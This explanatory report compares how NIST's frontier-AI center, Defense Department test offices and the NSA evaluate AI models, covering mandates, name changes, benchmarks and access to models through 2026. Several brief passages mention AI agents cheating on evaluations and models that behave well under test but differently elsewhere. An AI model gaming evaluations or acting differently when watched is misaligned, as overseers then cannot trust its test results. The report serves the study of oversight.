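# Civilian Standards Bodies and Military Test Offices as Evaluators of Frontier AI

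## Two kinds of government evaluator

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Governments test these models mainly to learn what harm they could help someone do and whether they are good enough for the government's own use. In the United States, offices with very different histories do this testing. A small center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, evaluates what models can do and where they are dangerous. Test offices in the Department of Defense judge whether equipment works when troops use it, and some of that equipment now contains AI. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has also had a formal role in measuring models' cyber capabilities.

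NIST and a military test office might both evaluate the same model. The evaluators at NIST want to know what it could help an attacker do. They might give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one called DualChem, which Scale AI produced with the NIST center to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry. The military office might test the model inside the Maven Smart System. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes Maven as the Defense Department's main AI platform for command and control and for combining intelligence. A military tester wants to know whether a headquarters staff, short of sleep and on a bad connection, does its job better with the model than without it.

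Evaluators at NIST worry when a model is good at chemistry, while military testers welcome most kinds of skill. The two groups also worry about opposite mistakes. NIST's evaluators are looking for threats, so they fear underrating the model. A determined attacker may spend weeks on prompts and tools that they had no time to try, so they look for the best performance anyone could get from it. Military testers are assessing equipment to buy, so they fear overrating the model and look for the performance an ordinary user would typically get. Honest evaluations of the same model can therefore differ, because it may be capable enough to be dangerous in an expert's hands but still too unreliable to give to a sergeant.

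Which of these questions an office asks depends a good deal on its department, legal mandate and reporting line.

### Measurement at NIST

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It is part of the Department of Commerce and is not a regulator, so it cannot take a product off the market or order a company to hand one over for testing. Its influence comes from producing methods good enough that others adopt them. The standards it helps write are voluntary, although a regulator or a large buyer can make one binding by writing it into a rule or contract.

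NIST specializes in measurement science, the study of how to define a quantity, measure it repeatably and state the uncertainty of the result. One of its reference materials is frozen human serum, sold with a certificate that gives the cholesterol concentration and the uncertainty of that figure. A clinical laboratory can run the serum through its own machine to see how far off the reading is, but doctors decide how much cholesterol is too much.

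Stating uncertainty matters just as much for an AI model. A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. A rival model that scores 74% on a test of the same size may be no better, and readers can't tell this from a ranking that omits the intervals.

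NIST has tested software in a similar way for decades. In its face recognition program, developers submit their algorithms, and NIST staff run them on photographs the developers do not have. NIST then publishes each algorithm's error rates, without setting a pass mark. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a more recent, related program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the evaluation. The data are exclusive because a developer may have trained its model on the questions and answers of any public test, so a high score on one could reflect memory as much as ability.

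The center that evaluates frontier models applies these habits to national security. According to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors and other hidden behavior in foreign systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

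The center's listed tasks also include representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is advocacy, and it fits poorly with measurement. A foreign regulator reading one of the center's evaluations has reason to keep in mind that its staff also argue the industry's case.

The center also has a small budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

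### Testing in the armed forces

Military testing starts from a requirement. A service decides, for example, that troops need a radio with a certain range. Engineers turn that need into a specification, a contractor builds the radio, and testers then check it in two ways. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, distinguishes them in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). Developmental testing takes place during development and compares a system or its components with the specification. Operational testing is a field test under realistic conditions. Title 10, section 139 of the US Code defines it as a test of whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users."

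Engineers call these two checks verification, which establishes that the builders met the stated requirements, and validation, which establishes that the product does what people wanted it for. A radio can pass every developmental test by transmitting at the specified power over the specified distance, then fail its operational test because a soldier in winter gloves cannot change the channel. In the legal definition, "effective" concerns the mission, which here means whether the unit using the radio got its messages through. "Suitable" concerns how practical the equipment is to use and maintain, such as how often it breaks and whether a unit can repair it in the field.

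For aircraft, the Air Force has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing strictly separate. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on AI in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the sequence. The program office buying the system writes a master plan with thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. If the system fails developmental testing, the engineers must rework it. If it passes, it moves to operational testing, where representative personnel use it in conditions as close as possible to combat. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. Only a system that passes both goes to the troops, and the service may still take years to declare it able to perform all its missions.

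Large permanent organizations do this work. The Air Force Test Center, which dates from 1951, brought the service's scattered testing into one organization, partly to standardize practice and partly to reduce accidents. One of its units, the 412th Test Wing, flies more than 7,400 missions a year, over 1,900 of them tests, according to the National Academies. The center does mostly developmental testing. The services have traditionally had separate agencies for operational testing, including the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Army Test and Evaluation Command. This separation keeps the engineers who developed a system from deciding whether it is ready for war.

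A larger conflict of interest remains. After a service has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon, its generals or admirals usually want to field it, and the service's test agency answers to them. Congress responded in 1983 by creating the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) inside the Department of Defense but outside the services. The president appoints the director from civilian life, and the director reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The services' agencies still run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programs, watches the tests and writes its own judgment of the results.

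The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gives the M16 rifle as an example of what went wrong before the office existed, saying that troops received it without adequate testing and that it failed in combat. The rifle jammed in Vietnam, sometimes during firefights. A House subcommittee that investigated in 1967 traced much of the trouble to a propellant that the Army had substituted for the one used in the rifle's development. Many soldiers also lacked cleaning kits. Testing a clean rifle with the original ammunition on a range would have revealed neither problem. The test needed typical soldiers with the ammunition and maintenance they would really have, which the legal definition of operational testing now requires.

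POGO explains that the law requires the office to assess major weapons before they go into mass production and to give Congress an unclassified annual report. The department cut the office's staff by more than half in 2025, which reduced its capacity to do this work. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website.

A frontier model fits this scheme poorly. Developmental testing needs a specification, and nobody writes a complete one for a model sold as useful for almost anything. Operational testing needs a mission and a set of users, which a model has only once someone builds it into a system such as Maven. Military testers therefore tend to evaluate a system that contains a model, while the NIST center can examine the model before anyone has decided how to use it.

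The strict sequence is also a problem. The National Academies committee concluded that the two-phase process had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data, and developers then have to retrain them. A retrained model is to some extent a new system, so the old test results may no longer hold. The Defense Science Board also wanted the department to move toward continuous testing, for weapons in general.

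### The National Security Agency

The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, but it is an intelligence agency rather than a test office. It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified networks. Its new role in AI comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, several departments run a classified process to benchmark the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold.

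The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but its evaluations of frontier models are not field trials with soldiers. Much like the NIST center, it asks what a model could do to a computer network. Its staff know how real intrusions work, including methods that no civilian laboratory has seen, and can build test tasks around them. The agency also has an interest in the results that a standards laboratory lacks, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is both a threat to American networks and a possible tool for gathering intelligence from foreign ones.

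Public access to the results also differs. The operational test office must give Congress an unclassified report every year. For the classified benchmarks, the executive order provides only for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate." Moving AI evaluation into the Department of Defense could therefore produce either a published judgment of whether a system works or a secret score of how dangerous a model is, depending on which part of the department does the evaluation.

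### The changes of name

The NIST center has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and said they would no longer limit innovators. The center stayed within NIST and kept to voluntary agreements, but its published mandate now focused on security risks, adversaries' systems and America's position in international competition.

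The next change was mostly in wording. By October 12, 2026, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on its web page repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". In one other small edit, the new text refers only to NIST staff, where the old text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in standards work. The page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, under the CAISI name, so anyone searching for the center's work has to try both names.

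The center was undergoing a larger change than its new name. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press wrote that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A center can thus stay on NIST's organization chart while its reporting line, which is part of its institutional home, moves elsewhere.

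The new vocabulary comes from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA explainer that the agency has since revised to match the order, gives the order's number as 14434. NIST's main page on AI, online since 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and has a modification date of September 30, one day after the order.

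According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the existing statute already covers as artificial intelligence. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which includes simple spam filters as well as frontier models. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities across nearly every field. An "SI evaluation" in a federal document from late 2026 is therefore an AI evaluation, and the term doesn't indicate whether the model outperforms people. A separate legal definition may follow, since the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

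Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of several departments in early December, in one case on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence," and existing laws keep the old term until Congress amends them.

The Department of Defense also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The department's announcement, which Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted, describes the office's job as putting tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale." The office promotes the use of AI and supports programs such as Maven. It is easy to confuse with an evaluator such as the operational test office, which exists to say when a system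 is not ready. The renaming also left outsiders with less information. Vincent reported that the office's redesigned website named only its head and the principal deputy, and that department spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of Maven.

The department also has a second name, the Department of War, which Trump gave it by executive order in September 2025. The two 2026 orders and the department's announcements use that name, though Vincent notes that a formal change also requires an act of Congress. The department's test offices and the NSA are the same under either name.

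### Chronology, 1983 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Congress creates the operational test office in the Department of Defense |
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the AI Safety Institute at NIST |
| 2025 | The Department of Defense cuts the operational test office's staff by more than half |
| June 3, 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI and stays within NIST |
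| September 2025 | Trump gives the Department of Defense the additional name Department of War |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a leading part in classified cyber benchmarking |
| July 30, 2026 | The operational test office removes links to its past annual reports |
| September 29, 2026 | Executive Order 14434 replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage |
| By October 12, 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
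| November 13, 2026 | The Defense Department's AI office becomes the Super Intelligence Office |

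## Choosing which risks to test

A mandate often names a harm in a word or two, and evaluators have to make many choices to turn those words into tasks they can score. The NIST center's mandate, for example, lists chemical weapons among several risks. According to FedScoop, the center's partner Scale AI asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Existing benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, so Scale decided to study realistic questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Its experts assembled 600 of them for the benchmark DualChem, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures.

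By then the evaluation of chemical weapons risk had become a test of how models handle dual-use chemistry questions. A high score doesn't show that a novice could make a nerve agent, because that also takes ingredients, equipment and practice. Another evaluator with the same mandate might have watched novices work in a laboratory, or tested whether a model helps people buy restricted chemicals without attracting notice.

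### The same skill as threat and tool

In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back its model Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that a few agencies had access to it anyway, including the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, was looking for newer AI technology for its own use. The evaluators at Commerce regard a model's being very good at finding software flaws as a hazard, while Cyber Command regards it as a merit.

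Testing a model as a tool and testing it as a threat can also produce very different numbers from the same data. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone testing it as a tool might report the 5%, because an analyst who asks once will usually get nothing. An attacker can run the model 50 times and needs only one success, so someone testing it as a threat would report the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. False alarms also matter less to an attacker, who can try each suggested flaw and discard those that don't work, than to a defender, who needs staff to check every report before anyone changes a working system.

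Still, the two can share an experimental design. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. A large uplift is worrying when amateurs are attempting a dangerous synthesis, but it is a reason to buy the model when intelligence analysts are writing their usual reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to such evaluations, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Military testers could probably use much of its method.

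The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assigned the two kinds of test to separate offices. The AI Safety Institute tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities, while the agencies considering a purchase were responsible for evaluating systems that the government might itself use for national security.

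The NSA is interested in frontier models as both an evaluator and a user. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that it wanted "access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access*, reported that the agency was talking to developers about evaluating their models and also hoped to acquire the best technology faster. Some NSA staff had already been using Anthropic's Mythos 5 but lost access in June, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

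An agency that wants to use a model has good reason to learn what the model can do, so its tests may be thorough. But its officers may be less eager to tell a software company about a flaw the model has found, since fixing the flaw would close a route into foreign networks.

NIST also tests tools for civilian purposes. Its AI Technology Evaluation will start with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). NIST also lists an agreement under which the center supports evaluations for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. A civilian laboratory can therefore test for both tools and threats, and the frontier center concentrates on threats because that is its mandate.

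### The center's mandate, line by line

The AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 with a broad assignment. The Commerce Department expected it to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to address known and emerging harms. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the institute was announced, had also asked NIST for guidelines on AI safety. NIST took the next step in July 2024 by releasing draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, according to *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington.

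The October 2024 memorandum was more specific, directing the institute to lead unclassified testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy." The institute was also to test, "as appropriate," for risks to privacy, freedom of expression and other civil rights, and for discrimination. Within 180 days it had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Those tests were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology and cyber among other subjects.

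In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons on the center's list of risks to test, but dropped autonomy and civil rights. It added a long passage on foreign systems, telling the center to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. Later that year, the center evaluated DeepSeek's models and checked how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

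The statement also called for the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" but did not define the phrase. The natural reading favors harms that a test can show today. If a model writes a program that breaks into a test server, the risk is clear. Loss of control is much harder to demonstrate, because a model that behaves well under test may behave differently elsewhere.

The mandate introduces the three risks with "such as", so they are only examples. This leaves the center's staff some room to study other risks, and they have done so. The NIST page for the center features a research post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and the center has since published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Both relate to loss of control, so removing autonomy from the mandate didn't end all work on that risk.

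The center's current page limits it to leading unclassified evaluations, as did the 2025 statement and the 2024 memorandum. In 2024, other agencies also had to build classified tests to complement the institute's and send it their results within 30 days, but the current page provides only for coordination with them.

### The 2024 division of labor and its replacement

The 2024 memorandum divided the classified work by type of weapon. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department led on nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile. Much of what is known about designing nuclear weapons is secret by law, so NIST's staff could hardly have written realistic questions about it.

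The memorandum instructed the NNSA to build automated tests and a way for human experts to probe the models by hand. The NNSA also had to test each model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make it more capable. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) presented this as work the department was already leading. Anthropic later said the NNSA had been assessing its models for nuclear proliferation risks since April 2024, six months before the memorandum.

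The arrangements for biology and chemistry were less settled. The institute could run unclassified tests, but before running classified ones it had to write a plan with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. This is difficult in biology, because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous could itself produce a more dangerous pathogen.

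On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about using AI. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced models quickly, adapt them to their missions and make sure they are reliable. It is not addressed to the secretary of commerce, and its public text does not mention NIST or biological, chemical or nuclear testing. The Energy Department, which had been told to find out whether models could help people build nuclear weapons, is now directed to develop AI for national security missions.

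The memorandum still provides for some testing. The NSA and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range and suggests red-team exercises with companies, in which a group plays the adversary. Those exercises are meant to protect American models from theft and attack.

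The idea of control also changed. In 2024 the concern was that a model might do harm autonomously. The 2026 memorandum requires systems to be "steerable, and controllable," and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also says that no company may be able to disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on unless the government approves. The concern is now at least as much about the vendor as about the model.

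The White House justified the new memorandum in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, by accusing the old one of imposing "ideological mandates" and leaving the military dependent on single vendors. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the new memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead saw it and the June 2 executive order as a turn toward caution. They seem to be using different baselines. Klare compares the two documents with the free hand that the administration gave companies in 2025, and by that standard any formal process is cautious. EPIC's complaint makes more sense when the new memorandum is compared with the 2024 one, which listed discrimination, privacy harms and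 excessive trust in automated advice as risks that agencies had to manage.

The public text of the 2026 memorandum may not include every testing assignment. A classified annex was due within 90 days, and it could assign testing for nuclear or biological risks.

Congress has put its own list into law, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum. The defense act of December 2025 requires the Defense Department to write a framework for assessing its major AI systems, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The framework must cover testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles." Intelligence agencies must track whether their AI systems are effective, safe and fair, among other qualities, and develop testing standards based on risk. The act also denies intelligence agencies the authority to have models altered to favor a viewpoint,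 according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

Kraus doubts the assessment framework will be as cautious in practice as on paper. In its AI strategy, the department says moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment."

### Risks and institutions in December 2026

In the table, "mandated" means a public text now in force gives the institution the task. "Tested" means a public account describes the institution testing a frontier model for that risk, at any date. "Neither" means the task does not appear in the center's page, Executive Order 14409, the 2026 memorandum or Kraus's account of the defense act, and no such test is public. Secret mandates and tests could change several entries.

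| Risk | NIST center | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Energy Department | Rest of the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Mandated (NIST); tested (2024 joint test with the UK) | Mandated (Federal Register) | Neither | Mandated for the security of its own AI (Kraus) |
| Biological | Mandated (NIST); tested (2024 joint test with the UK) | Neither | Neither; 2024 pilot mandate rescinded (White House, 2024) | Neither |
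| Chemical | Mandated (NIST); tested with Scale AI (FedScoop) | Neither | Neither; 2024 pilot mandate rescinded (White House, 2024) | Neither |
| Nuclear | Neither | Neither | Tested (Anthropic's account); 2024 mandate rescinded (White House, 2026) | Neither |
| Foreign influence and censorship | Mandated (NIST); tested (2025 DeepSeek evaluation) | Mandated to analyze foreign AI (White House, 2026) | Neither | Neither |
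| Deception and loss of control | Not named in the mandate; work on cheating by agents (NIST) | Mandated for AI it adopts (White House, 2026) | Mandated for its national security AI (White House, 2026) | Mandated for AI it adopts (White House, 2026) |
| Bias and consumer harm | Neither | Mandated for fairness of its own AI (Kraus) | Neither | Mandated as "ethical principles" (Kraus); tested (medical chatbot exercise) |
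| Mission performance | Neither for military use; supports civilian purchasing (NIST) | Mandated (Kraus) | Mandated for its national security AI (White House, 2026) | Mandated (Kraus) |
| Human-machine teaming | Neither; draft uplift methods could apply (NIST) | Neither | Neither | Mandated through tests with typical users (Title 10, section 139) |

The medical exercise in the table took place before the change of administration. The Defense Department announced in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested language models for summarizing notes and giving medical advice and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

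### What falls between the institutions

No agency has a public mandate to run classified tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The NIST center can ask models about published science, but it cannot use secret knowledge of how past weapons programs overcame their technical problems. An evaluator would need that knowledge to judge whether a model supplies the missing steps. The classified process under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. No agency has a public mandate to test models for nuclear risks either, although the NNSA still has the necessary expertise and may well be continuing its tests.

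Several bodies are partly responsible for testing for loss of control. Each national security agency is supposed to check the AI it adopts, but those checks cover only its own systems. No public text assigns anyone to examine a new model for deception or dangerous autonomy before its general release. The words "such as" in the NIST center's list of risks would allow it to do so, if its leaders wanted to and had the money.

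Testing does even less for ordinary consumers. The mandates on fairness apply to the government's own AI, and none of these institutions is responsible for checking whether a popular chatbot gives bad advice to teenagers or treats job applicants unequally. The center's mandate to test for foreign influence covers slant in adversaries' models but not in American ones. Federal policy forbids national security agencies to use AI that embeds ideological bias, but the 2026 memorandum doesn't say how to measure that bias.

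Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House had told developers it would leave open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, out of the new voluntary testing program. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was promoting the worldwide adoption of American open-source AI. The NIST center can download open-weight models itself and has evaluated Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Its mandate also covers American systems, so it could evaluate American open-weight models without new authority. Closed models can also go untested under the program because developers may decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

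*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) raises a more basic objection to how institutions choose which AI risks to test. Traditional safety engineers start with the amount of harm that society will accept, then check whether a system in a particular use stays below it. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Nobody has agreed on comparable figures for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have instead set looser standards of their own, which make it easier to field unreliable models in the military.

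Their argument is strongest for tools. A test office can count how often a targeting aid makes a mistake, and someone accountable can decide how many mistakes are too many. The argument is harder to apply to threats. Starr could use accident records and the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no useful record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate a yearly death rate, and attacks would have to happen before there could be one.

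### Three explanations for the gaps

The gaps may come from the evaluators' institutional homes. NIST lacks secret knowledge, military testers care about missions and the NSA cares about networks, so each may leave out what doesn't concern it. The gaps could also come from a change of administration, or from some risks being easier to measure than others.

The events of June 2025 count against the first explanation. The center stayed at NIST, but under a new president its mandate no longer included autonomy and civil rights. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, and his commerce secretary presented the new center as a break with earlier policy. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, OpenAI and Anthropic also later renegotiated their testing agreements to match the center's new directives. The National reported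 that a related NIST consortium had dropped "safety" from its name and turned to innovation and adoption.

But cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons stayed on the list under both presidents, which politics doesn't explain. An early draft of the 2025 announcement left the center's responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name."

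Cyber is on every list and was the first capability to get a formal threshold, partly because it is the easiest dangerous capability to test. An attack can be run on an isolated network where it harms nobody, and a computer can check within seconds whether it worked. By contrast, nobody can ethically test whether novices with a chatbot could cause an epidemic.

Convenience is a poor explanation for why civil rights testing was dropped. An evaluator can submit the same job application under different names and compare the model's answers, which is cheap and easy to repeat. The 2024 memorandum also included nuclear risks, although testing for them requires classified information and staff with security clearances. The law requires tests with soldiers even though they are expensive and slow.

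The institutional home better explains who tests tools. Biden's memorandum left that work to the agencies that would use them, and Trump's does the same. The home also explains why NIST's work on weapons stays unclassified. It is less clear whether it explains the narrow scope of the 2026 process. The administration was the same as in 2025, but the NSA took a leading part and the formal process covered only cyber, which suggests that the new home narrowed the scope. But officials may have become alarmed about hacking first and then picked the NSA because it knows most about it, in which case the risk determined the home.

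Bias is a useful check on all three explanations. It disappeared from the civilian center's list in June 2025, but that December Congress required intelligence agencies to track the fairness of their own AI, and Trump signed the act. So neither a security agency nor this administration rules out work on bias. But the act didn't give anyone the job of testing the models the public uses. The memoranda and Congress have treated fairness as part of buying AI responsibly, and since June 2025 no federal text has treated it as a danger that evaluators should look for in every frontier model.

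## Getting access to models and keeping the evaluator independent

After choosing a risk to test for, an evaluator needs access to the model. Anyone can pay to use a commercial model, but the public version is often the wrong one to test because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. For example, a model that can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine requests in ten would score about 6%. An attacker who got around the refusals, or stole the model's parameters, would have a model that scores 60%. If the model is closed, only its developer can supply a copy without the refusals, or any copy before release.

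### What the NIST center can ask for

The center gets such copies through voluntary agreements. MeriTalk reports that the center announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, and developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That number is hard to interpret because an evaluation could mean an afternoon's benchmark run or weeks of attempts to break the model.

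The agreements also support testing in classified settings, although the center's mandate is to lead unclassified work. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes. An Energy Department specialist could therefore use secret questions about weapons to test a model that the government accessed through CAISI. Such tests could fill some of the gaps in classified testing, but only if the agencies choose to run them.

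A developer can still refuse access, delay it, or provide only the ordinary public version. The process under Executive Order 14409, with its 30-day access period, is also voluntary. The White House finalized a framework for that testing in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what developers were being asked to do. In May, the Commerce Department also removed a section of its website about CAISI's three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

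An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason not to annoy it, because a developer that dislikes one evaluation can give less access to its next model. There is no public evidence that the center has softened a finding to keep its access.

The government has ways to compel developers. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order was an export control, which CAISI has no power to impose. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but that its work seems to have had little influence on the decision.

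CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. A developer deciding whether to lend CAISI an unprotected model now has to consider what else the department might do with the results.

### What military testers can demand

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the director of the operational test office the right to see any Department of Defense records and data that the director considers necessary. The services must promptly report the results of their operational tests, and the director can send observers to the tests and the preparations for them. Since 2018 the right has also covered the data behind simulations that the services propose to use in testing. If troops start using a system before its operational testing is finished, another section of the Code gives the director access to records of its performance, at a time and in a manner that the secretary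 of defense decides.

A right to test data does not guarantee prompt delivery. In the 2010 memo *Timely Provision of Test Data*, the director of the operational test office, DOT&E, cited section 139 and set out what he expected from the organizations holding the data. He wanted raw data as well as processed results. An evaluator who sees only a contractor's summary has to trust the contractor's decisions about which failures to count.

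Section 139 gives the director a right of access only to material "in the Department of Defense," and this limit matters for frontier models. The Army owns the tanks it buys, so testers can take them apart or fire shells at them. But when it pays for a model that runs on a supplier's computers, it receives only the model's answers. The developer keeps the parameters, the training data and its own safety tests, and the director has no right to them unless a contract has brought them into the department. A military tester who wants a version without safeguards must get the buying office to negotiate for it or ask the developer to provide it voluntarily, as NIST does.

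Military law is stricter about who designs the test. *10 USC 2399* bars a contractor that helped develop a system for the department from helping to set the criteria for evaluating it in operational testing. The NIST center has no comparable rule. Scale AI, its partner on the chemistry benchmark DualChem, sells training data to AI developers, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. A military test office would have to ask whether Scale had worked on any model under test, though these ties don't make DualChem a bad benchmark.

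### When a buyer falls out with its supplier

Early in 2026, the Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the fight was partly about personal dislike between the negotiators.

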